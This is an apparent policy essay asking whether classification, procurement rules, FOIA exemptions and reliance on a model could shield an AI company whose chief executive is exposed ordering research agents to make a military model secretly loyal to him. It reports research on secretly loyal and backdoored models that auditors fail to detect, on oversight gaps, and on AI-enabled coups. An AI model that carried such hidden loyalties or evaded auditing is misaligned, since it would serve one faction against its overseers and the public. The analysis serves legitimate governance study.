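# Could national security protect an AI company whose leaders were exposed seeking power?

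## What would it mean for an AI company's power grab to be exposed and then protected?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. There are only a handful, most of them in the United States, and their customers include governments and armed forces. Some researchers worry that the leaders of one of these companies could use its models for a power grab, which is an attempt by a person or small group to gain control over a state or society without lawful authority.

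The most familiar power grab is the coup. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson described its two usual forms. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to seize important buildings and announce that they have won, and they succeed if enough of the army believes them. In an executive coup, which Davidson illustrates with Venezuela, a head of state who took office legally fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. Both kinds need many people to go along. The leaders of an AI company have neither troops nor public office, but Davidson worries that capable enough AI could replace the people a coup needs.

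Exposure means that credible evidence of the attempt reaches people outside the group behind it. A remedy is an act that stops the attempt or removes its gains, such as an injunction (a court order requiring or forbidding an action), a prosecution, a dismissal or the loss of access to models. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects exposure to bring a remedy when a researcher is caught tampering with a model, because the researcher would be fired, prosecuted or shut out of the industry and would find a second attempt much harder. He adds that deterrence needs a credible response as well as credible detection, but leaves the response to people who design institutions.

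His example is a lone researcher, but a chief executive whose models the army depends on may have friends in government who could offer a shield. A shield here means any legal or practical barrier between exposure and remedy that the state supplies. A clever lawyer or a docile board can also delay a remedy, but they don't count as shields because the state doesn't supply them.

### Two routes open to company leaders

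In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in detail how AI could make a coup easier. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, which they thought might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. AI workers that openly obey whoever heads an institution would mainly help presidents and generals, while company executives have more to gain from AI that is secretly loyal to them and from exclusive access to powerful models.

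A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI model, to serve one person or group. A fully developed secret loyalty would shape what the model does whenever the interests of that person or group are at stake, whereas a simple backdoor makes a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger.

In the process that Davidson and colleagues describe, AI systems come to do most of the research that produces new AI systems. An executive can then instruct them to build the loyalty into the next generation without involving any employees. That generation builds it into the one after, and eventually a model with the loyalty passes the military's tests and goes into service. Davidson told AXRP that having such models in a tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

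Parts of this already exist. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger gave narrow loyalties to models from the Qwen-2.5 family. Auditors who could only query the models failed to tell them from normal ones, and asking the models outright never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for. More ambitious loyalties are harder to create. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme for a master across many situations, though they thought this could change soon.

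AI research with little human oversight, the condition that Davidson and colleagues stress, is now much closer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published. AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The paper is about agents that go wrong on their own rather than scheming executives, but an executive could exploit the same gap in oversight. People still set the overall direction of research and approve major releases. That is less reassuring when the suspect runs the company, because senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, as Banerjee and Aarne observe.

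Exclusive access is the simpler route. A few people keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan political strategy, break into military systems or design weapons that no employee knows about. One estimate is that the largest AI company could have computing power of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Davidson and colleagues divide this by estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. The two routes also reinforce each other, since someone with the best research models can hide a loyalty that nobody else's tools will find. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* presents a scenario based on this idea.

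Davidson and colleagues expect executives or officials to demand exclusive access to advanced AI "on security or productivity grounds", and such a demand may be sincere. They also think that AI able to design weapons should not circulate widely, and that AI able to hack should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether a company was restricting access to its best model to protect the country or to protect its chief executive's plans.

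Hardly anyone could openly defend a secret loyalty, but a company could defend the secrecy that hides it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A team that could only question the model failed. Weights and training data are also what a developer most needs to keep from foreign spies. Davidson and colleagues note that a company might deny auditors such access on grounds of safety, national security or intellectual property, and any of those reasons might be genuine.

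### An invented case

Suppose a developer supplies models to a classified military network. An employee leaks company logs to a newspaper that show the chief executive ordering the company's AI research agents to make the next military model secretly loyal to the chief executive personally. One message suggests that some defence officials knew about the order. Nobody outside can tell whether they did, or whether the agents carried it out.

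Logs are a likely form of such evidence. Banerjee points out that when AI agents do the technical work, the only human input is the attacker's message to them, in which the attacker has to state fairly plainly what they want.

There is no known case of this kind. The nearest real episode was in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it. Nothing in that episode suggests that Musk ordered it. The invented case does have a realistic setting, though. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that frontier models already serve military personnel on classified networks and support targeting.

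### From a leak to a remedy

Before the newspaper story leads to a remedy, the evidence must become public, an authority must accept it, someone with legal power must act, and the people who receive the order must obey it. A government can interfere with each of these steps.

The public can read only the pages that leaked. The military has its own records of what it asked for, what it tested and whom the company briefed. Officials can withhold those through classification, the executive's system for restricting information whose release it judges harmful to national security. The public then sees only the company's side of the exchange. Officials can also take action against the employee who leaked, which discourages others from leaking.

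Acceptance is hard to get because, even if the logs prove that the chief executive gave an order, somebody still has to test whether the model on the network carries the loyalty. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the agencies that could run such tests are all in the executive branch, and their evaluations are secret. The government could probably learn a good deal if it wanted to. Banerjee suggests giving models from several companies the same task and looking for discrepancies, which works as long as no company is far ahead of the rest. But if the defence department announced that it had looked and found nothing, a judge or a member of Congress would have little evidence to dispute the claim.

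Even if an authority accepts the evidence, a prosecutor still has to bring charges, a court has to issue an injunction, or a contracting officer has to cancel the contract. The executive branch can stop its own prosecutors and contracting officers from acting, and it can tell a court that the evidence is too sensitive to use or that the government had approved the conduct.

A reluctant prosecutor could also point to uncertainty in the law. Banerjee and Aarne write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government takes part. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested that law against insiders who use legitimate access to subvert a model. Davidson and colleagues go further and give inserting secret loyalties as an example of an act that may not be technically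 illegal.

A court order could also be hard to enforce. If a judge orders the model off the network, staff with security clearances have to remove it, and few other people could check that they had. Commanders may say that operations depend on the model and ask for more time. If a successor model has already inherited the loyalty, removing the model the judge named achieves little.

An order can also fail without any help from the state. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a government tries to break up an AI company, and the chief executive has a robot workforce build drones to neutralise key officials. That company needs no shield because it has become stronger than the government. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the more general point that companies, states and the parts of a government can restrain one another only while none of them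 is far ahead of the rest in planning and acting. A shield matters before that point, while courts and prosecutors could still stop the company.

Breaking one step blocks only one path to a remedy, and there are usually several. The board could dismiss the chief executive without waiting for a prosecutor, and a commercial customer could leave because of the newspaper story alone. A government would therefore have to restrain many people to protect the company completely, but it may not need to. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect AI agents to run the whole research process without human involvement at some point between 2027 and 2028. If the companies are even roughly right, several new generations of models could be in service by the time a three-year lawsuit ends, and the delay alone would have provided most of the protection.

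### Three kinds of protection

In the weakest form of protection, officials carry on as if nothing had been exposed. Prosecutors open no case, the military renews the company's contract, and nobody has to explain why. No other form of protection is as easy to give or as hard to prove, but it doesn't stop anyone else from acting against the company.

Blocking others takes more effort, because the government has to use its powers to stop a remedy that somebody else is pursuing. It might ask a court to keep the logs out of a private lawsuit, or forbid engineers with clearances from testifying before Congress. An official generally has to sign something and give a reason for such moves, which gives a judge or journalist something to examine.

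Officials may also be hiding their own part in the conduct that came to light. State complicity means that they joined, approved or knowingly tolerated it. They are then protecting themselves, and the company benefits only as long as its fate depends on theirs. They might even let the chief executive go to prison on a narrow charge, provided that the trial never examined who in government knew.

Whether officials knew also affects how likely protection is. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer. By that reasoning, the chief executive in the invented case should expect no protection, because a model on a military network that answers to him threatens the president and the generals first. This is a good argument, but it assumes that officials have nothing to lose from an investigation. The Foundation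 itself sees no such incentive for officials to look for hidden loyalties that favour themselves. Officials who merely tolerated the order would also have something to lose, though less, and so might officials who had vouched for the model without knowing of the order.

These motives are difficult to separate from outside. If the defence department classifies every record connected with the logs, it may be guarding real secrets, since the records could reveal what the military does with the model. It may also be sparing a supplier that it cannot easily replace, or covering for its own staff. In each case, it would say publicly that acting against the developer, or discussing its conduct openly, would harm the country's security. This national-security framing can be true even when the people who offer it have something to hide. One rough test is whether they let outsiders with clearances,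 such as a judge or legislators from both parties, read the records in private. This would pose little risk to military secrets but a serious one to any officials named in the records.

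## How does work for defence and intelligence agencies make a developer hard to punish?

Officials can protect a developer because they need its model, even if they don't like the company and have nothing to hide. In the invented case, the army would have to find another way to do the model's work before anyone could safely take it off the network. Until then, punishing the company would also take a tool away from soldiers.

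### How an agency comes to depend on a model

Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and the servers. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how such systems usually work. Secret documents stay in a separate library. When an analyst asks a question, the software fetches documents the analyst is allowed to read, and the model uses them to write an answer without keeping them or learning from them.

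Staff and software adapt to the model they have, so replacing it can be hard even though the agency keeps its secrets when the model is removed. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, fed satellite images and other data into Claude for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to sources in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. In early March 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026).

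A replacement model needs security approval for those networks, and contractors have to rebuild and retest whatever software they attached to the old one. That software greatly affects how useful a model is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced the same amount of work as four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, and complained of being unable to connect its models to other software or to an inbox.

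Once an agency depends on a model, cancelling the contract may hurt the agency more than the company. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. According to the National Law Review, the company's valuation reportedly passed $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it. Also banning other contractors from using the model in defence work would cost the developer more, but those contractors would then have to replace the model too.

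### Who supplies the classified networks

The present arrangements grew out of four contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, and these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on classified networks.

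On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the deals cover networks for information classified up to secret and networks for more restricted data.

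These eight companies are not all interchangeable for the Pentagon. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly as cloud providers, although Microsoft and Amazon also build models. Nvidia and the startup Reflection make open models and were new to classified work, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Reflection had not yet released a model to the public when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon in July why it had chosen the company. That leaves OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the most likely replacements for one another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Google has agreed to classified deployment, but neither the announcement nor Michael's remarks show how much classified work its Gemini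 models do.

Outsiders know little about the terms of the Pentagon's AI contracts. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". OpenAI has published some of its own limits, and its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These limits bind the customer, so they would not help a contracting officer who wanted to drop the supplier because of something its chief executive had done.

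### How long it took to remove Claude

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The United States attacked Iran the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in that war to assess intelligence and identify targets. NPR, which relayed the report in WXXI News' *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, had not confirmed it at the time.

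A week after the order, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent senior leaders a memo giving them 180 days to phase out Anthropic's products, starting with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) reports that Davies also allowed exemptions for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". The Pentagon was therefore prepared to keep using a supplier it had just called a national-security risk.

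The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. The press reported a classified deal with xAI four days before Hegseth's order, and OpenAI announced its own the day after. By March 9, Pentagon officials said they had cleared both companies' models for classified systems. Replacing Anthropic's products took much longer. Michael put the changeover at about 90% complete on September 10, and the Pentagon announced only on October 5 that it had stopped using the products. That was 220 days after the order and more than a month past the deadline.

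The accounts of the last few weeks conflict. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. The BBC's sources, including former officials and defence contractors, said Claude was still supporting operations against Iran in the week before the October announcement. Michael had reason to make the move sound easy, and several of the sources were anonymous. But even on Michael's figures, some classified work still depended on Claude after the deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

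Seven months is only a rough measure of how hard it is to stop using a model. It may be too high for an emergency, because officials who thought a model was taking orders from an enemy could switch it off in a day and put up with worse intelligence for a while. It may also be too low for the invented case. Claude kept working while the Pentagon replaced it, but a chief executive facing prison might threaten to withdraw the service, or offer to keep it running in return for leniency. The loss of Claude does seem to have been temporary, at least according to Michael, who said Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

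During those seven months, a model under suspicion would also keep helping to choose targets. If commanders told a judge they needed more time, they would be right for much of that period.

### Exclusion from federal contracts

An agency doesn't need a criminal conviction to stop buying from a company. Suspension bars a company from new federal contracts while an investigation or court case continues, and debarment bars it for a set period. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) kept the rule that a company is barred as soon as an agency gives notice that it proposes to debar it. It also recognised a milder option, a warning letter that lets the company keep competing for contracts while the official decides.

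Exclusion mainly affects future business, however. *9.405-1 Continuation of current contracts*, part of the general federal purchasing rules, lets agencies continue existing contracts unless the head of the agency directs otherwise. The head can also approve further orders by giving compelling reasons in writing. So in the invented case, the army could debar the developer and keep using its model under the existing contract.

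The Pentagon's own rule, *209.405 Effect of listing*, gives examples of compelling reasons to do business with a barred contractor, including urgency and the lack of any other supplier. FindLaw's copy of the rule also lists cases in which national defence requires those dealings to continue. A developer whose model supports a war might qualify on all three grounds.

In another of the rule's examples, a department may deal with an excluded company if the company has an agreement with some department that covers the events behind the exclusion and includes a decision not to debar it. A friendly department could therefore settle with the developer on easy terms, and others could rely on that settlement if a stricter agency later excluded the developer.

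The Pentagon has to notify the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, in writing when it uses one of these exceptions. That creates a record, but that agency is also part of the executive branch. The details may change, since the government is partway through the largest rewrite of its purchasing rules in over 40 years, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026).

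### The review of SpaceX's contracts

In June 2025, during a public dispute with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. Dragon was the only American craft that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

The White House then told the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, so that it would be ready if it chose to retaliate. Four people familiar with the order described it to Reuters, whose report KSL published as *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. Futurism reported that the General Services Administration wanted to learn whether competitors could do the same jobs for less money. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported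 that officials had decided most of the contracts were too critical to the Defense Department and NASA to eliminate. Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025) quotes the passage.

This is good evidence that dependence can restrain even a president with a personal grudge. It is weaker evidence about a power grab, because nobody had accused SpaceX of wrongdoing that would justify cancelling its contracts. Trump would have had a much stronger case for cancelling them anyway if Musk had tampered with a military system.

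The episode matters more now that SpaceX owns xAI. An official who wanted to punish the company over Grok would also have to consider its rockets and satellites. Even if the official tried to exclude only the AI business, the owner could threaten to withhold launches, as Musk did with Dragon. A sister business can therefore protect a developer even when the developer's model is easy to replace.

### Why dependence can also turn an agency against its supplier

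An agency that relies on a model has the most to lose if the model secretly serves somebody else, and its staff see how the model behaves every day. The removal of Claude shows that an agency's concerns about a model can outweigh the difficulty of switching. The Pentagon gave up the only frontier model on its classified network during a war, over a disagreement about contract terms. Its dependence on Claude delayed the removal but didn't prevent Anthropic's exclusion.

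The law also gives agencies broad power to remove suppliers. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the head of an agency exclude a technology supplier to protect national security, and in urgent cases the agency can act first and notify the supplier afterwards. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), partly because Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic is still contesting the decision. A secret loyalty would be a much clearer case than a refusal, because it comes close to a risk that the Act covers, that someone may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a product.

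Using the law against a secret loyalty would still require somebody to find it. Users notice when a model refuses a task, but a model with a hidden loyalty might work perfectly for years. Its use may also leave little evidence. German notes that secure systems often erase questions and answers after each session, so investigators would depend on whatever separate logs the agency kept. The developer would probably hold the best evidence, because an executive would build in a loyalty during training or through an update. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, and the court relied instead on the company's control over training and possible updates.

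The Pentagon's preferences could also help an executive seeking power. In its contract with OpenAI, the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Anthropic argued with the Pentagon in public, but somebody planning a power grab would do better to agree to every term and supply a model that did whatever officers asked until the power grab began.

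### What several suppliers change

Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. With several approved models, officials can no longer truthfully claim that only one company can do the work, unless the job needs something the others lack. They can also compare the suspect model's answers with a rival's and move the work to another model.

How much it helps to have several suppliers depends on how the Pentagon uses their models. Michael said that the models had different strengths "depending on the mission". If each unit builds software around its favourite, each will depend on a single supplier, and the Pentagon will have several such dependencies instead of one. To avoid that, units would have to keep a second model ready for the same task and practise switching to it. This takes money and staff time, and if units skip it, nobody will notice until there is a crisis.

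There are also few possible suppliers. With Anthropic already excluded, removing one of the three most likely suppliers would leave two, and officials would be more reluctant with each removal. Even having many suppliers would help little if one developer's models became far more capable than the rest. A military unit could then apply for an exemption like the one in Davies's memo and truthfully say that no viable alternative existed.

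## What can classification hide once a story is out?

Even if the army could replace the model tomorrow, someone would first have to show that it should. In the hypothetical case, much of the evidence missing from the leaked logs is in government files, and most people who know what those files contain hold security clearances. After a story is out, classification can still stop readers from finding out how much of it is true.

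### Who can classify a company's work

Most American classification rests on a presidential order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order allows the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials authorized in writing to classify information if they can describe how its disclosure could damage national security. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include military operations, technology that bears on national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems connected with national security.

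A company can't classify anything itself. The order covers its work when the government owns or controls that work, or when the company produced it for the government. Employees who copy classified details into a new document must carry over the markings. A contractor that creates something new it believes needs classification must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The company under suspicion could therefore be the one that asks the government to classify its records.

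Information can be classified only if it has a connection to the government, which limits what an agency could hide. An agency could easily classify a report on how a military model performs. Logs from research that the company paid for itself would be harder to classify. A message in which the chief executive demands a model's personal loyalty would hardly count as produced for the government, though an agency might still classify technical details in it.

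### The rule against hiding crimes

Section 1.7 of the order bars officials from classifying information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to spare a person or organisation embarrassment. On paper, this rules out using classification to protect the developer or officials who knew what it was doing.

But the rule is about an official's purpose, and a secret loyalty in a military model is a security vulnerability. Publishing the test results while soldiers still used the model could help an enemy. An official could classify the results for that reason, even if doing so also concealed a crime. Courts have accepted that records of illegal conduct can be properly secret. In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York let the CIA withhold records about waterboarding, although the president had already banned the practice as unlawful.

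Enforcement happens mostly inside the executive branch. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, can order an agency to declassify information. Employees with access to it can also challenge its classification and appeal to a panel of officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments and other parts of the executive branch. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. An agency that loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime. Officials who knowingly break the rule can lose their jobs or clearances, but the order gives outsiders no right to sue them.

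The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) offers outsiders another way to reach a judge. Anyone can request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The law's first exemption, reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, lets agencies withhold classified records only if they are "in fact properly classified". The judge can read the records in private. But judges usually defer to officials about what would harm security, and a requester who has never seen a record will struggle to prove that someone classified it for a bad reason. Congress also has procedures for declassifying intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that Congress has the final say in some of them.

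The 2009 order still appears to be in force. ISOO's director described it in August 2026 as the source of the classification rules, and in late September ISOO was still issuing guidance on handling classified material. But a president could rewrite the order at any time, including section 1.7, so the rule is a better defence against a mid-level official acting alone than against a president who wants to protect the developer.

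### What a leak doesn't confirm

Under the order, a leak does not declassify information. The official guidance on the government's standard nondisclosure agreement treats anyone who has signed it and confirms that a published report is accurate as making another unauthorised disclosure. An engineer with a clearance might therefore recognise the logs in the newspaper as genuine but be unable to tell the reporter.

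Under FOIA, an agency generally can't withhold information that it has already officially acknowledged. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many of these cases, set out a strict test for official acknowledgement in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). The requested information must be as specific as what the government has released and must match it, and the earlier release must have been official and documented. A newspaper report doesn't meet this test, however accurate, and neither does a disclosure by Congress. One agency's statement usually doesn't bind another.

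An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine under the cover story that Howard Hughes was mining the seabed. After newspapers exposed the operation in 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit told the CIA to justify that refusal in public as fully as it could, but did not order it to release anything. The 2009 order allows the same response when the existence of records is itself classified.

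Officials can lose this protection by speaking publicly about a secret. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had discussed the strikes in public. The CIA could still argue for withholding each record.

Agencies give similar answers about their dealings with companies. The FBI has refused to confirm or deny having records of payments to social media companies, citing an exemption for law-enforcement techniques rather than classification. The group suing for the records argues in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) that the bureau has acknowledged for years that it reimburses companies for answering legal demands. This is one side's account, and the case was still before the court in June. If the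 FBI wins, an agency in the invented case might be able to hide even the existence of its correspondence with the developer without classifying any of it.

### Whom a cleared engineer can tell

An engineer who can't talk to a reporter may still be able to report misconduct, but the legal protection depends on which agency the company works for. If the developer supplies an ordinary part of the Defense Department, such as an army logistics unit, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code protects employees who report lawbreaking related to the contract. They can report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a contracting official or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An engineer fired for reporting can complain to the inspector general and, if that fails, sue the company. The engineer still can't share classified details with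 anyone who isn't cleared to see them.

That law does not cover contractors' employees who report on an intelligence agency's activities, even if the agency belongs to the Defense Department, as the National Security Agency (NSA) does. They are protected instead by section 3234 of title 50, which Congress extended to contractors' employees in January 2018. It covers lawful reports to recipients such as an intelligence agency's head or inspector general, the director of national intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. Unlike section 4701, it does not give employees the right to sue. Congress left enforcement to the president, so an engineer whose report implicated the administration would have to ask that same administration for help.

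Neither law protects someone who gives classified material to a newspaper. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor's employee, to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site a classified NSA report on Russian election hacking. The leaker in the invented case would be safer if the logs were ordinary company records. But prosecutors might still argue that the Espionage Act, the main law they use against leakers, covers the logs, because it refers to information about national defence and does not require that information to be marked as classified.

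### Why an insider may not find out either

An inspector general who received the engineer's report would still have to find out what the model does. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes this difficulty in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. One box is the AI system, whose workings even its makers cannot fully explain, and the other is the secrecy around national-security work. The public relies on legislators, judges and inspectors to examine secret programmes on its behalf, but when those programmes use AI, these officials may not be able to learn from the files how the system reached its decisions.

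Deeks mainly worries about governments that use AI badly or unlawfully, rather than developers that corrupt it. In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she argued that technology companies could serve as a check on secret government activity because they know about it and have the expertise to question it. A company can't serve as that check when it is the suspect. It may also be the only party that fully understands the model, and it holds the weights and training data that auditors would need.

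The two boxes would also make a clean test result hard to trust, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the government's experts had used a method that could find a secret loyalty. Outside auditors with clearances could help if the government let them in and the developer cooperated.

### The unpublished rules for reviewing frontier models

The government's programme for reviewing new models shows how much it can withhold even when nobody is trying to expose a crime. The programme began when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026) on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) explains that several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the NSA would decide which models crossed it.

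The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model. Selected "trusted partners" could then use the model before its general release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that only the benchmark had to be classified. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. The official added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

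The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or the trusted partners. Some details leaked immediately, with sources telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

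Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It said it was not seeking classified information. In mid-September it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the programme's legal basis and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse for software flaws. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

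On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
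| A draft executive order of May 24, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by November 6, so the exemptions are still only the government's claims.

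The government says that 29 of the 30 records contain classified information. It withheld the other one, the draft order, without claiming that it was classified, so the public can't see the only document offered on the programme's legal basis. The government also says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that it received for national-security purposes. Even if a judge rejected the claim that the names are classified, the judge could still let the government withhold them as business information.

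The claim that the framework itself is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The official may have been careless, only part of the text may be classified, or someone may have classified it later. The 2009 order allows later classification even after a FOIA request has arrived, if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. Showing the text to selected companies doesn't prevent later classification, because that isn't public disclosure.

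The government also warned in its letter of "grave damage" to national security. That phrase doesn't match any of the order's three levels of harm from disclosure, which are "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage". The mismatch may be loose drafting, but it gives a judge good reason to ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

### What the leaked logs would leave unproved

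One objection is that governments are bad at keeping large secrets, and in the invented case the secret is already out. Leaks can lead to remedies. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. That June Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order that required a Verizon company to hand over telephone records under a different programme. The government quickly confirmed that the order was genuine. The American Civil Liberties Union, a customer of that company, could then show that the programme had affected it, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful.

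Snowden's document was unusually good evidence, though, because it was a court order that named the company and described the records, and officials acknowledged it. The logs in the invented case come from the company. If genuine, they are strong evidence that the chief executive gave the order, but the company could call them forged, and the engineers best able to contradict that claim might have signed nondisclosure agreements. The single message about defence officials is weak evidence that those officials knew.

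The Defense Department could test the model for a secret loyalty, then classify the result as a vulnerability in one of its systems. This might be entirely justified while the model was in use. The department could also refuse to confirm that it had run any tests. It could withhold its lawyers' advice under the exemption that covers the draft order, and it could withhold parts of its correspondence with the developer as confidential business information. If someone sued the company, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security.

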